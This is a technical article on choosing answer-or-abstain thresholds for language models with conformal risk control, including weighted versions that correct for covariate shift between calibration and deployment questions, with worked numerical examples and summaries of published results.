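# Weighted conformal thresholds for deciding when a language model should answer or abstain under distribution shift

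## Abstention rules and the standard conformal threshold

A language model produces a fluent reply to nearly any question, whether or not the reply is correct. To limit errors, developers can add a rule for deciding, on each question, whether to release the model's answer, retrieve documents and let the model try again, abstain (usually with "I don't know"), or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Statisticians have studied the choice between answering and abstaining since C.-K. Chow's work of 1957, under the names selective prediction and classification with a reject option. Retrieving documents and passing the question on fit the same framework as alternatives to abstaining.

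The usual rule compares a risk score with a threshold, τ. The system computes the score before releasing an answer, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. The system answers if the score is at most τ and abstains otherwise. Raising τ produces more answers and more errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes choosing τ to answer as many questions as possible within a limit on errors as "the central calibration problem".

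Developers can also train the model itself to abstain. This fixes its answer rate (the share of questions it answers), whereas an operator can move τ at any time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches on three models and three sets of factual questions, setting τ so that the answer rates matched. With a good risk score, about 84% of the answers that the threshold withheld were wrong, almost the same share as for the trained model. The trained model still made fewer errors, but this was because it had become better at answering.

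### Risk scores

The risk score that takes the least compute is based on the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, with a low probability meaning a high risk. This works acceptably for short answers, but the probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues noted in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024).

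Another option is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, a common version, groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Sampling takes extra computation, and it doesn't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. A trained probe avoids the sampling. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer will be correct. It needs labelled examples for training.

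Which score works best depends on the model. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, semantic entropy scored higher than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) but lower for Qwen3 4B (0.844 against 0.888). Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Combining the two scores usually helped. The models are small, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

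Questions with no correct answer are a separate difficulty. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), wrong answers and unanswerable questions overlapped in answer confidence, so a threshold on confidence alone had to reject most correct answers to keep the unanswerable questions out. On the models where this threshold met its error limits, it retained only 12 to 31% of correct answers. A learned score that combined confidence with answerability met the same limits on two of those models while retaining 81% and 88% of correct answers.

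A good ranking can greatly reduce errors, but it does not determine which τ meets a stated error limit. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), answering only the 20% of questions on which a Qwen model was most confident cut its error rate from 43.9% to 9.8% in English, but only from 57.0% to 35.4% in Arabic. The same policy therefore kept the error rate below 10% in English but far exceeded that limit in Arabic. Choosing a τ that meets a stated limit requires labelled data and a rule for using them.

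### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, is such a rule. Its original purpose was to return a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the split version, which practitioners use most because it requires fitting the model only once. For a multiple-choice question, the split version works as follows.

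1. Set aside a calibration set: n labelled questions that played no part in training.
2. Choose a function s(x, y) that is large when y looks like an unlikely answer to question x. Minus the model's probability for y will do.
3. Compute this score for each calibration question paired with its correct answer.
4. Sort the n scores and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
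5. For a new question x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The score here is assigned to a question paired with a candidate answer, while a risk score is assigned to a question alone. The set coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the correct answer, is at least 1 − α.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration questions and the new question doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Suppose n = 99 and α = 0.1, so that q is the 90th smallest calibration score. Under exchangeability, the new question's score, computed with its correct answer, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. It is at most q exactly when it ranks in the first 90, which happens with probability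 90/100. Ties can only raise that probability.

The same argument explains the n + 1. With ten calibration scores, the new score has eleven possible positions. For α = 0.1, the corrected rule takes the tenth smallest score, which gives a coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. Taking the ninth smallest, because nine is 90% of ten, would give a coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%. With fewer than nine calibration questions, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and the procedure has to return every possible answer.

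The coverage guarantee holds even when the model is poor, although a poor model gives large sets. The guarantee is an average over draws of the calibration set and over new questions, so coverage can be below 90% for a particular calibration set or kind of question. The guarantee fails if developers fit the scoring function on the calibration questions, because the scores there would then look better than the scores on new questions.

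### Conformal risk control for abstention

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that a set of candidates is awkward for a system that has to give one answer or none. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues generalised conformal prediction from set coverage to other kinds of error in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Their calibration rule keeps the expected value of a bounded loss below a limit α, provided the loss never rises as the rule becomes more cautious.

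For abstention, the loss on a question is 1 if the system answers it and the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Abstaining costs nothing. Write Lᵢ(τ) for the loss on calibration question i at threshold τ. Raising τ can turn a loss of 0 into a loss of 1 but never the reverse, so the condition holds. The operator fixes a grid of possible thresholds before looking at the calibration data and then chooses the largest τ on the grid with

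(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no τ passes, the system abstains on every question. Under exchangeability, the probability that the system answers the next question and gets it wrong is at most α.

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares the operator's threshold τ with the threshold τ* that an observer would choose if they already knew the new question's label. The observer picks the largest grid threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The operator's test uses 1 in place of the new question's loss, which is never more than 1, so any τ that passes the operator's test also passes the observer's. Hence τ ≤ τ*, and the new question's loss at τ is no larger than its loss at τ*. The observer's choice does not depend on the order of the n + 1 questions. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss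 at τ* is their average loss, which is at most α.

The proof uses monotonicity to infer a smaller loss from τ ≤ τ*. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the operator chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recasts the proof in terms of stability. A monotone loss makes the chosen threshold stable when one data point is removed, and this stability gives the guarantee.

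A finite grid has a largest passing threshold whenever any grid value passes. On a continuous scale there is no largest one, because each loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the question's risk score, and the passing thresholds run up to a jump without including it. A coarse grid makes the model answer fewer questions, but the guarantee still holds.

With this loss, the rule reduces to a quantile. The sum of the losses at τ is the number of calibration questions that the model gets wrong and whose risk score is at most τ. Let k be α(n + 1) rounded down. The inequality holds when this number is at most k − 1, so τ must be below the k-th smallest risk score among the wrongly answered calibration questions. The rule sets τ to the largest grid point below that score.

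If n = 999 and α = 0.05, then k = 50. If the model gets 300 of the 999 questions wrong, the operator sorts the risk scores of those 300 and sets τ just below the fiftieth lowest. On the calibration set, the system would have released 49 of the 300 wrong answers (fewer if the grid is coarse) and withheld the rest. The scores of correctly answered questions don't affect τ, but they do affect the answer rate, and the system is more useful when more of them lie below τ. If the model makes fewer than k errors, the operator sets τ to the top of the grid and the system answers everything.

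The rank argument from split conformal prediction also applies here. We give every correctly answered question an infinite score and leave the other scores unchanged. The model then answers a new question wrongly, instead of abstaining, only if the question's score is below the k-th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), and so at most α.

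### Conformal abstention in 2024

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied this rule to language models in 2024, and knew of no earlier work that had used conformal prediction to design an abstention mechanism. They used Gemini Pro, a Google model that later models have surpassed. Their preferred score was a match count. The model gave one main answer and ten further samples, then judged how many of the samples agreed with the main answer in the context of the question. The system answered when the count was high enough, which is the threshold rule above with the sign of the score reversed.

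They tested it on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a reasoning task about people's schedules where the model's answers are often long. On Temporal Sequences, with α = 0.1 and 3,200 calibration questions, the match-count rule released wrong answers on 6.5% of test questions and abstained on 11.2%. The log-probability rule released wrong answers on 8.4% and abstained on 21.9%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well. Both scores carry the same guarantee, so the choice between them mainly affects how often the system answers.

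Small calibration sets led to frequent abstention. With 15 questions and α = 0.1, k is 1, so the rule allows no wrong answers in the calibration data. In this setting, the match-count rule abstained on 58% of test questions on average.

The guarantee in these experiments limits errors as judged by an automatic grader, which can itself be wrong. The researchers checked the grader by hand on 100 question-answer pairs. For Temporal Sequences, a standard word-overlap measure made 45 mistakes, so they instead had the model rate the similarity between its answer and the reference, and tuned the cut-off until 4 mistakes remained. They calculated that the true error rate could still exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points, so a 10% limit on graded errors is only a 15% limit on real ones.

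The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried rules that keep the error rate within the limit with 95% probability over the draw of that set. The simplest one adds a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At n = 1,000 the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, which uses most of a 5% error limit, compared with about 0.1 points for the standard rule. Sharper bounds for yes-or-no losses narrow the gap, and with large calibration sets the researchers saw little difference between those bounds and the standard rule.

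### Four promises about errors

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object to the quantity that the 2024 rule limits. They argue that because a user can see whether the system has answered, the useful quantity is the chance that an answer is correct given that the system gave one. The table compares the competing quantities for a model that would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. The system answers 400 of the 1,000, 40 of them wrongly.

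| Promise | What it limits | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | The probability that a prediction set contains the correct answer | Not fixed by these counts |
| Joint error rate | The share of all questions that the system answers wrongly | 40/1,000 = 4% |
| Selective error rate | The share of the system's answers that are wrong | 40/400 = 10% |
| Chance of answering when wrong | The share of would-be errors that the system releases | 40/300 = 13.3% |

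The joint error rate equals the selective error rate times the answer rate, and also equals the model's overall error rate times the chance of answering when wrong. Conformal risk control with the loss above limits only the joint error rate, not the other quantities in the table. If the same system answered only 50 questions and got 40 of them wrong, its joint error rate would still be 4%, but 80% of its answers would be wrong. A reasonable risk score makes such an extreme case unlikely, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

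A model can also have a low joint error rate simply because it rarely answers. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The joint error rates are 0.05% and 8%, but the second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Any error rate should therefore be reported with the answer rate.

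The selective error rate is closer to what a user cares about, but it does not fit the standard rule because it is not monotone in τ. Raising τ enough to answer one more question lowers the rate if that answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss stays non-monotone even when rewritten without the ratio, so controlling this rate requires other methods.

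Limiting the chance of answering when the answer would be wrong is simpler. The operator discards the correctly answered calibration questions and applies the rank argument to the rest. With 300 wrong answers and a limit of 5%, τ goes just below the 15th smallest of their risk scores, because 0.05 × 301 rounds down to 15. The joint limit of 5% used the same sorted list but stopped at the 50th, so a reader who confuses the two limits will misjudge how often the system gives wrong answers by a factor of more than three. Xu and colleagues use the corresponding lower limit on the chance of answering when the answer would be correct as a step towards their own guarantee.

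Some systems build a prediction set and answer only when it has a single member. This rule controls the joint error rate, which is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Each of these errors is a case where the set misses the correct answer, and the total probability of a miss is at most α. However, 95% set coverage does not guarantee 95% accuracy on the questions the system answers.

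*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) works out the selective error rate for questions with two possible answers. A set with both answers always contains the correct one and an empty set never does, so all other misses come from single-member sets. If exactly 5% of sets miss the correct answer, none are empty and 40% have one member, then 5/40, or 12.5%, of the accepted answers are wrong. Several earlier papers had used conflicting formulas for this rate, and the 2025 paper found none fully correct for the usual case of a finite calibration set. With more than two possible answers, a larger set can also miss the correct one, so the selective error rate is even harder to determine from the coverage level.

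### When deployed questions differ

Every guarantee so far requires the deployment questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. In practice, the distribution that the calibration questions come from (the source) often differs from the distribution of questions in deployment (the target).

- Covariate shift is a change in which questions people ask, while the chance of error on any given question stays the same.
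- Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, while the questions that go with a given answer keep the same distribution.
- A changed error relation means that the chance of error on the same question is different, for instance because the facts have changed since calibration or because the developer has updated the model.

Covariate shift alone can push the error rate of the standard threshold above its limit. Suppose that 90% of calibration questions are routine and 10% are specialist, and that at the chosen τ the system answers wrongly on 2% of the routine questions and 20% of the specialist ones. The joint error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, within a limit of 5%. If half of the deployed questions are specialist, the same τ gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The rate rises even though the model is no worse at either kind of question, because specialist questions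 make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of deployment. Reweighting the calibration questions can correct this mismatch when the operator knows both mixtures.

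## Reweighting the calibration data when the weights are known

If specialist questions make up 10% of the calibration set but half of deployment, each specialist calibration question should count for more and each routine one for less. Each question's importance weight w is its probability under the target distribution (deployment) divided by its probability under the source distribution (calibration). A specialist question therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a routine one has a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. For any fixed threshold, the error rate in deployment equals the average of weight times loss over the source distribution. With error rates of 2% on routine questions and 20% on specialist ones, 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% gives the true deployment rate of 11% without requiring any labels from deployment.

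A weighted average over a finite calibration set only estimates the error rate, and an operator who picks the highest threshold with an acceptable estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too low. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to build the weights into conformal prediction so that its guarantee holds for any number of calibration questions, provided the weights are correct.

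### Weighted exchangeability

If we shuffle the n calibration questions and the new question together, each with its correct answer, and hide which one is new, then under exchangeability each of the n + 1 questions is equally likely to be the new one. The standard guarantee relies only on this fact about the data.

Under covariate shift the chances are unequal, but they are still easy to compute. Let p(zᵢ) be the probability under the source of drawing question i together with its answer. Under the target this probability is w(xᵢ)p(zᵢ), where the weight depends only on the question xᵢ because nothing else has changed. If question i is the new one, the probability of the whole pile is the product of all n + 1 source probabilities, times w(xᵢ). That product is the same whichever question is new, so it cancels:

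P(question i is the new one, given the pile) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

Suppose a pile contains one calibration question and one new question, and one of the two is routine and the other specialist. With the mixtures above, the chance that the calibration question is routine and the new one is specialist is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The specialist question is therefore the new one with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. The formula gives the same answer, 5/(5 + 0.56), where 5 is the specialist question's weight and 0.56 is the routine question's.

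Tibshirani and colleagues call data weighted exchangeable when the joint density is the product of one weight function per data point and a function that does not depend on the order of the points. Exchangeable data are the special case where every weight function equals 1. Independent draws from different distributions, such as those under covariate shift, are also weighted exchangeable if the distributions overlap.

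Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) showed in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the argument doesn't require even this condition. It works for any joint density if one can compute how probable each ordering of the data is. But the number of orderings grows factorially with the number of data points, so the general method is impractical unless the density factors in a way that simplifies the computation.

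### The weighted quantile

To build a prediction set, the operator gives each calibration score its question's share of the total weight. The new question's score is unknown because it depends on the correct answer, so the operator assigns its share to a score of infinity. The operator then adds up the shares, starting from the lowest score, and the cut-off q is the score at which the sum first reaches 1 − α. The set consists of every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q, and it contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

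The proof conditions on the n + 1 examples but not on which one is new. The new score then equals each example's score with probability equal to that example's normalized weight. By the definition of a quantile, it is therefore at or below the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of the n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. The operator can't compute this quantile without the new score, so the method replaces that score with infinity. This can only raise the quantile and enlarge the prediction set, so the guarantee still holds.

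The share at infinity is necessary even when there is no shift. With equal weights, it corresponds to the n + 1 in the standard rule, and Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that the exact guarantee fails without it. The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, which cancels when the operator computes the shares.

### The weighted risk rule

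Angelopoulos and colleagues carried the weights over to conformal risk control. With the same abstention loss Lᵢ(τ) as in the standard rule, the operator picks the largest τ on the grid with

(w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + w_new) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new) ≤ α,

where w_new is the weight of the new question. If no τ passes, the system abstains. With all weights equal to 1, this is the standard rule.

The proof differs from the standard one only in using a weighted average of the losses instead of a plain one. The observer who knows the new question's label picks τ* as the largest grid threshold at which the weighted average of all n + 1 losses is at most α, and the operator's τ is still never above τ*. Given the pile of n + 1 questions, the new question is question i with probability proportional to wᵢ, so its expected loss at τ* equals this weighted average and is therefore at most α.

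As without weights, a poor model or risk score costs answers but does not break the guarantee.

### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of source questions are routine and 20% are specialist, and that a random sample of 100 calibration questions matches this mix exactly. The two kinds are equally common in deployment. Each routine question therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each specialist question has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the 100 weights add up to 100. The operator sets α = 0.10 and considers three thresholds. The last three columns of the table give the left-hand side of the test under each rule.

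| τ | Wrong answers released (routine + specialist) | Standard rule | Weighted rule, new question routine | Weighted rule, new question specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 + 2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.4 | 4 + 4 | 8.9% | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 6 + 7 | 13.9% | 21.7% | 23.2% |

The operator picks 0.4 under the standard rule, because (8 + 1)/101 = 8.9%. But at that threshold the system gives wrong answers to 5% of the routine calibration questions and 20% of the specialist ones. If those rates are typical, the joint error rate in deployment is 12.5%.

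Under the weighted rule, the eight errors at τ = 0.4 have a total weight of 4 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5 = 12.5. For a specialist question, the test gives (12.5 + 2.5)/(100 + 2.5) = 14.6%, so the operator has to lower τ to 0.3, where the test gives (6.25 + 2.5)/102.5 = 8.5%. The choice from this grid is the same for a routine question.

On a finer grid, the two kinds of question can get different thresholds. Suppose that at τ = 0.35 the system releases two routine errors and three specialist ones, with a total weight of 8.75. The test gives 9.3% for a routine question and 11.0% for a specialist one, so the system would use 0.35 for routine questions and 0.3 for specialist ones. The results differ only because of w_new, which accounts for the possibility that the new question might be an error.

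If w_new is large enough, the system abstains whatever the scores are. Even if the calibration set contained no errors, the test would still require w_new/(100 + w_new) ≤ 0.10, which fails once w_new exceeds 11.1. A third kind of question that makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target would have a weight of 20. A calibration set of 100 would probably contain none of these questions, and the system would abstain on all of them. The cut-off grows in proportion to the size of the calibration set, since the weights average 1 over the source. With 1,000 calibration questions it would be about 111, and the system could answer these questions too.

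### Other ways to use the same labels

The operator could keep the standard rule and accept a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound how much weaker it gets by the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. Since the loss on a question lies between 0 and 1, moving from the source to the target can raise the average loss by at most this distance. In the example the distance is 0.3, because routine questions fall from 80% to 50%. A 10% limit therefore becomes a 40% limit, which is of little use.

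Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, discusses two other options, both from earlier work by Park and colleagues. One is to run an unweighted rule with the limit α/B, where B is an upper bound on the weights. This works because the error rate under the target is at most B times the rate under the source. In the example, the limit becomes 4%, and even τ = 0.3 fails the standard test, so the system would answer nothing unless the grid included lower thresholds.

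The other option is to keep each calibration question with probability w/B and discard the rest, which leaves a smaller sample from the target. Here it would keep all 20 specialist questions and about a quarter of the 80 routine ones. The operator would discard about 60 labels, and two operators with the same data could get different thresholds. The weighted rule uses every label and always gives the same threshold for the same data.

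Collecting more source labels does not help an operator who ignores the shift. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) found that a Bayesian method designed for exchangeable data missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because the extra data narrowed its posterior around the wrong error rate.

### When an operator can know the weights

The weights are easiest to know when the shift changes only the sizes of a few groups. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study this case, where a group's weight is its share of the target divided by its share of the source. Their example is a survey of a city's students in which some schools are more willing to take part than others, but each school samples its students at random. For a language model, the developers might set the source shares by deciding how many questions of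 each kind to send for labelling, then get the target shares by counting each kind in the deployment logs. The operator can also choose the target shares. Giving every group the same share yields a guarantee on the average error rate across groups.

The operator doesn't need to know anything about the questions within each group, but the mix of questions within each group must be the same in calibration and deployment. If the specialist questions in deployment are harder than those in the calibration set, 2.5 is the wrong weight for many of them, even if the groups' overall shares are right.

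Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for shifts that work through one recorded, low-dimensional attribute. If the distribution of the attribute changes but the distribution of inputs for each value of the attribute stays the same, the ratio for the attribute equals the ratio for the whole input. One hospital could use this to get prediction sets from another without revealing which of its patients have a sensitive trait. It would share each patient's other data, but for the trait it would share only the fraction of patients who have it.

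In other cases the system causes the shift itself. Prinster and colleagues study systems that choose their own next data point, such as those used in active learning (where a model picks which examples people label next) and protein design. The operator knows the system's selection rule and can compute the weights from it. The simpler theorem assumes that the target distribution does not depend on the calibration data. These systems violate that assumption, so Prinster and colleagues derive different weights.

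Outside such cases, an operator usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled prompts, and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

### The standard and weighted guarantees compared

| | Standard rule | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate averaged over | Questions like those in the calibration set | The target mix |
| Assumptions | Calibration and new questions are exchangeable | Independent draws, a known ratio, overlap, and the same chance of error on any given question |
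| Threshold | The same for every new question | Lower for new questions with a larger weight |
| Influence of one question | 1/(n + 1) of the total | Its weight divided by the total weight |
| Spread of the realised error rate | Depends on n and α | Also depends on the weights and on where the errors fall |

Overlap means that every kind of question in the target also has some chance of appearing in the source. Without it, the weight is infinite for questions that the source never produces. The guarantee still holds if the operator can recognise these questions and have the system abstain on them, since the loss is zero when the system abstains, but it may fail if some go unrecognised.

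The weighted rule allows the mix of questions to change, but it still requires, as exchangeability does, that the chance of error on a given question stay the same. If that chance changes, for instance after a model update, no weighting of the questions will correct for it.

Operators who want a single threshold for every question can safely compute τ for the largest weight that can occur, because a larger w_new never raises the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues give another version for weights of at most W, which replaces w_new in the numerator with W and the whole denominator with n + 1. In the example, this gives 8.7% at τ = 0.3, so the chosen threshold is the same. This version requires the exact ratio, because a constant factor no longer cancels.

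How cautious each rule can be depends on how much a single question can influence it. With no ties, standard conformal prediction covers at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues could not find a similar upper bound for the weighted version without further conditions on the weights. If one question holds a fifth of the total weight, the weighted average can jump by 20 percentage points at that question's score, and the operator may have to stop well short of the limit.

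Neither rule guarantees an error rate for each prompt. The weighted rule limits the average error rate over one known mix of questions, so a low rate on routine questions can offset a high one on specialist questions. At τ = 0.3 in the example, the system answers wrongly on 2 of the 20 specialist questions. A standard test on that group alone would give (2 + 1)/21 = 14.3% and fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that a guarantee for every question would hold under every covariate shift, but no method can provide one in general without further assumptions. Guarantees for each group are possible, but Bhattacharyya and Barber note that they are useful only when each group has a fairly large number of calibration questions.

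Neither rule limits the share of the system's answers that are wrong, because the tests above don't use the number of questions the system answers.

### How far the error rate can stray for one calibration set

Like the standard guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the operator's set may give an error rate above α. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage*, Pournaderi notes that with a large calibration set and continuous scores, the standard rule's error rate exceeds α for about half of all calibration sets, even without a shift.

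Weighting usually makes coverage vary more around the limit. Tibshirani and colleagues measured this on 1,503 NASA records of noise from aircraft wing sections, which they split at random 5,000 times. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test records and aimed for 90% coverage. The standard method covered 90.2% on average without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised the average under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from one split to the next. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) shows the same effect in simulations with an 80% target, where weighting gave the coverage distribution heavier tails.

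A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the 100-question example, it is 100²/(80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000/156.25 = 64. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this formula, which they describe as a heuristic. They ran the standard method, without a shift, on a random subset of the calibration records equal in number to the effective sample size. The spread of coverage closely matched the spread for the weighted method on the full set. Lou and Luo later derived the same formula from a Bayesian model of the unknown source distribution.

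The formula uses only the weights, so it does not account for which questions the system gets wrong. Suppose the true error rates at τ = 0.3 equal the observed ones, 2.5% for routine and 10% for specialist questions. The joint error rate in deployment is then 6.25%. Over repeated draws of 100 source questions, the weighted estimate of this rate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A sample of 64 questions from the target would give 3.0 points, and a sample of 48 would give 3.5. For estimating this rate, the 100 labels are therefore about as informative as 48 labels from the target, because most errors fall on the questions with large weights. The equivalent number would be about 40 if all the errors fell on specialist questions, and more than 100 if they all fell on routine ones.

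Pournaderi turns this observation into explicit bounds. In his example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, so its weight is about 21, while all other weights are just under 1. Earlier bounds depended on the largest weight and treated the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. With an error limit of 5%, the rare subgroup can account for only part of the allowed errors. The new bound depends mainly on the average weight over the 5% of target questions with the largest weights. This average is 5.2, so the calibration set is treated as if it were about 5 times smaller.

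An operator can use these bounds to get a guarantee for their particular calibration set by lowering α by a safety margin. Small sets need a large margin. With a 5% limit, 95% confidence and weights of up to 4, the margin uses up the entire limit unless there are at least 1,100 calibration questions. A cruder inequality would require 9,600.

The spread narrows as labels accumulate, at a rate that depends on the average squared weight. In the later paper, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi proves that the error in the weighted estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n exactly when this average over the source is finite. This holds even if the largest weight is unbounded. If the average is infinite, as when extreme weights are too common, the error shrinks more slowly and the usual margins are invalid. The paper also shows that the share at infinity makes a difference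 smaller than 1/√n, so it matters mostly for small calibration sets.

Lou and Luo handle the same problem by simulation. In each repetition, their method multiplies each question's weight by a random number from an exponential distribution and recomputes the weighted error curve, including a worst-case entry for the new question. This gives one plausible version of the deployed error rate at every threshold. The operator then picks the most permissive threshold that stays within α in, say, 95% of the repetitions. If the weighted rule's threshold is stricter, the method uses that one. The 95% is a degree of belief given the data and the weights, and it matches a real failure rate exactly only when the data are exchangeable. For the shifted case, Lou and Luo prove a separate bound, with added terms for errors in the weights and for changes in the error relation.

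### The cost in informativeness

A valid rule may still be too cautious to be useful. In *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for prediction sets, which become larger when the rule is more cautious. In an abstention system, the same caution would lower the threshold, and the model would answer less often.

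Their theoretical bound on the size of the sets increases with the largest weight and decreases as the calibration set grows. They tested this by locating radio transmitters in Belgium from the signal strength at 137 base stations. Some stations switch off together to save energy, and the operator controls how often, so the weights are known. These stations were off 50% of the time in the source data and 50%, 75% or 90% of the time in the target data. The system returned a circle around its best guess, and the loss was the distance from the circle to the true position.

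With 500 calibration points, the circles were about the same size under all three conditions. With 100 points, they grew sharply as the shift increased. In another test, the researchers divided 1,500 points between training the model and calibrating it. As the shift increased, more of the data had to go to calibration to keep the circles reasonably small.

The result for 500 points is encouraging, but the shifts were mild when expressed as weights. A shift from 50% to 90% gives a largest weight of 1.8 and an effective sample size of about 61 for every 100 points. These values are close to those in the 100-question example, and far from those in a deployment where some kinds of question are 20 times as common as in the source. The experiment also used distances and circles, so it does not show how many questions a language model could still answer.

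Large weights weaken the guarantee even more when the loss can fall as the threshold rises. For such losses, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, proved that the risk of the usual rule on a finite grid exceeds α by at most an explicit amount, which grows slowly with the number of grid points and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They extended the result to known weights of at most W, which make the main term of this bound W times as large. For a grid of 100 thresholds and a loss between 0 and 1, that term is 5.6 percentage points at n = 1,000 without a shift. With weights of up to 2.5, it is about 14 points, which is larger than a 10% risk limit itself, and at n = 10,000 it is still about 4.5 points.

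The weighted result also requires the most cautious threshold on the grid to be safe in deployment by some margin. An abstention system can usually meet this condition by including a threshold at which it never answers. The joint error rate is monotone and does not need this extra margin. The error rate among answered questions is not monotone, so an operator who wants to limit it under a shift cannot rely on the exact weighted guarantee.

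## Estimating the weights from prompts

Most operators have the calibration questions and a log of unlabeled deployment prompts, but don't know the source or target distribution. They can still estimate the weights, because the weighted rule requires only the ratio of the two distributions, and a classifier can learn that ratio directly.

The operator pools the source questions with the deployment prompts and trains a classifier to predict which of the two a prompt came from. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to deployment. By Bayes' rule,

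w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × (number of source questions / number of deployment prompts).

In the example where specialist questions make up 20% of the source and half of the target, a pool of 1,000 source questions and 500 deployment prompts contains about 200 specialist questions from the source and 250 from deployment. An ideal classifier assigns a specialist question p = 250/450, which gives odds of 1.25. Doubling the odds gives the correct weight of 2.5. The factor of two is the same for every question, so it cancels in the weighted rule.

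### The cost of errors in the weights

Estimated weights are the exact weights for a different target, namely the distribution that results from reweighting the source with them. As *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) explains, the exact guarantee still holds for that distribution, and the loss on the real target depends on how far apart the two are. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) gives the bound, which comes from earlier work by Lei and Candès:

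set coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

Here ŵ is the estimated weight, scaled to average 1 over the source, and the expectation is over the source too. The operator must fit ŵ on data separate from the calibration set. The subtracted term is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the joint error rate can exceed α by at most this distance.

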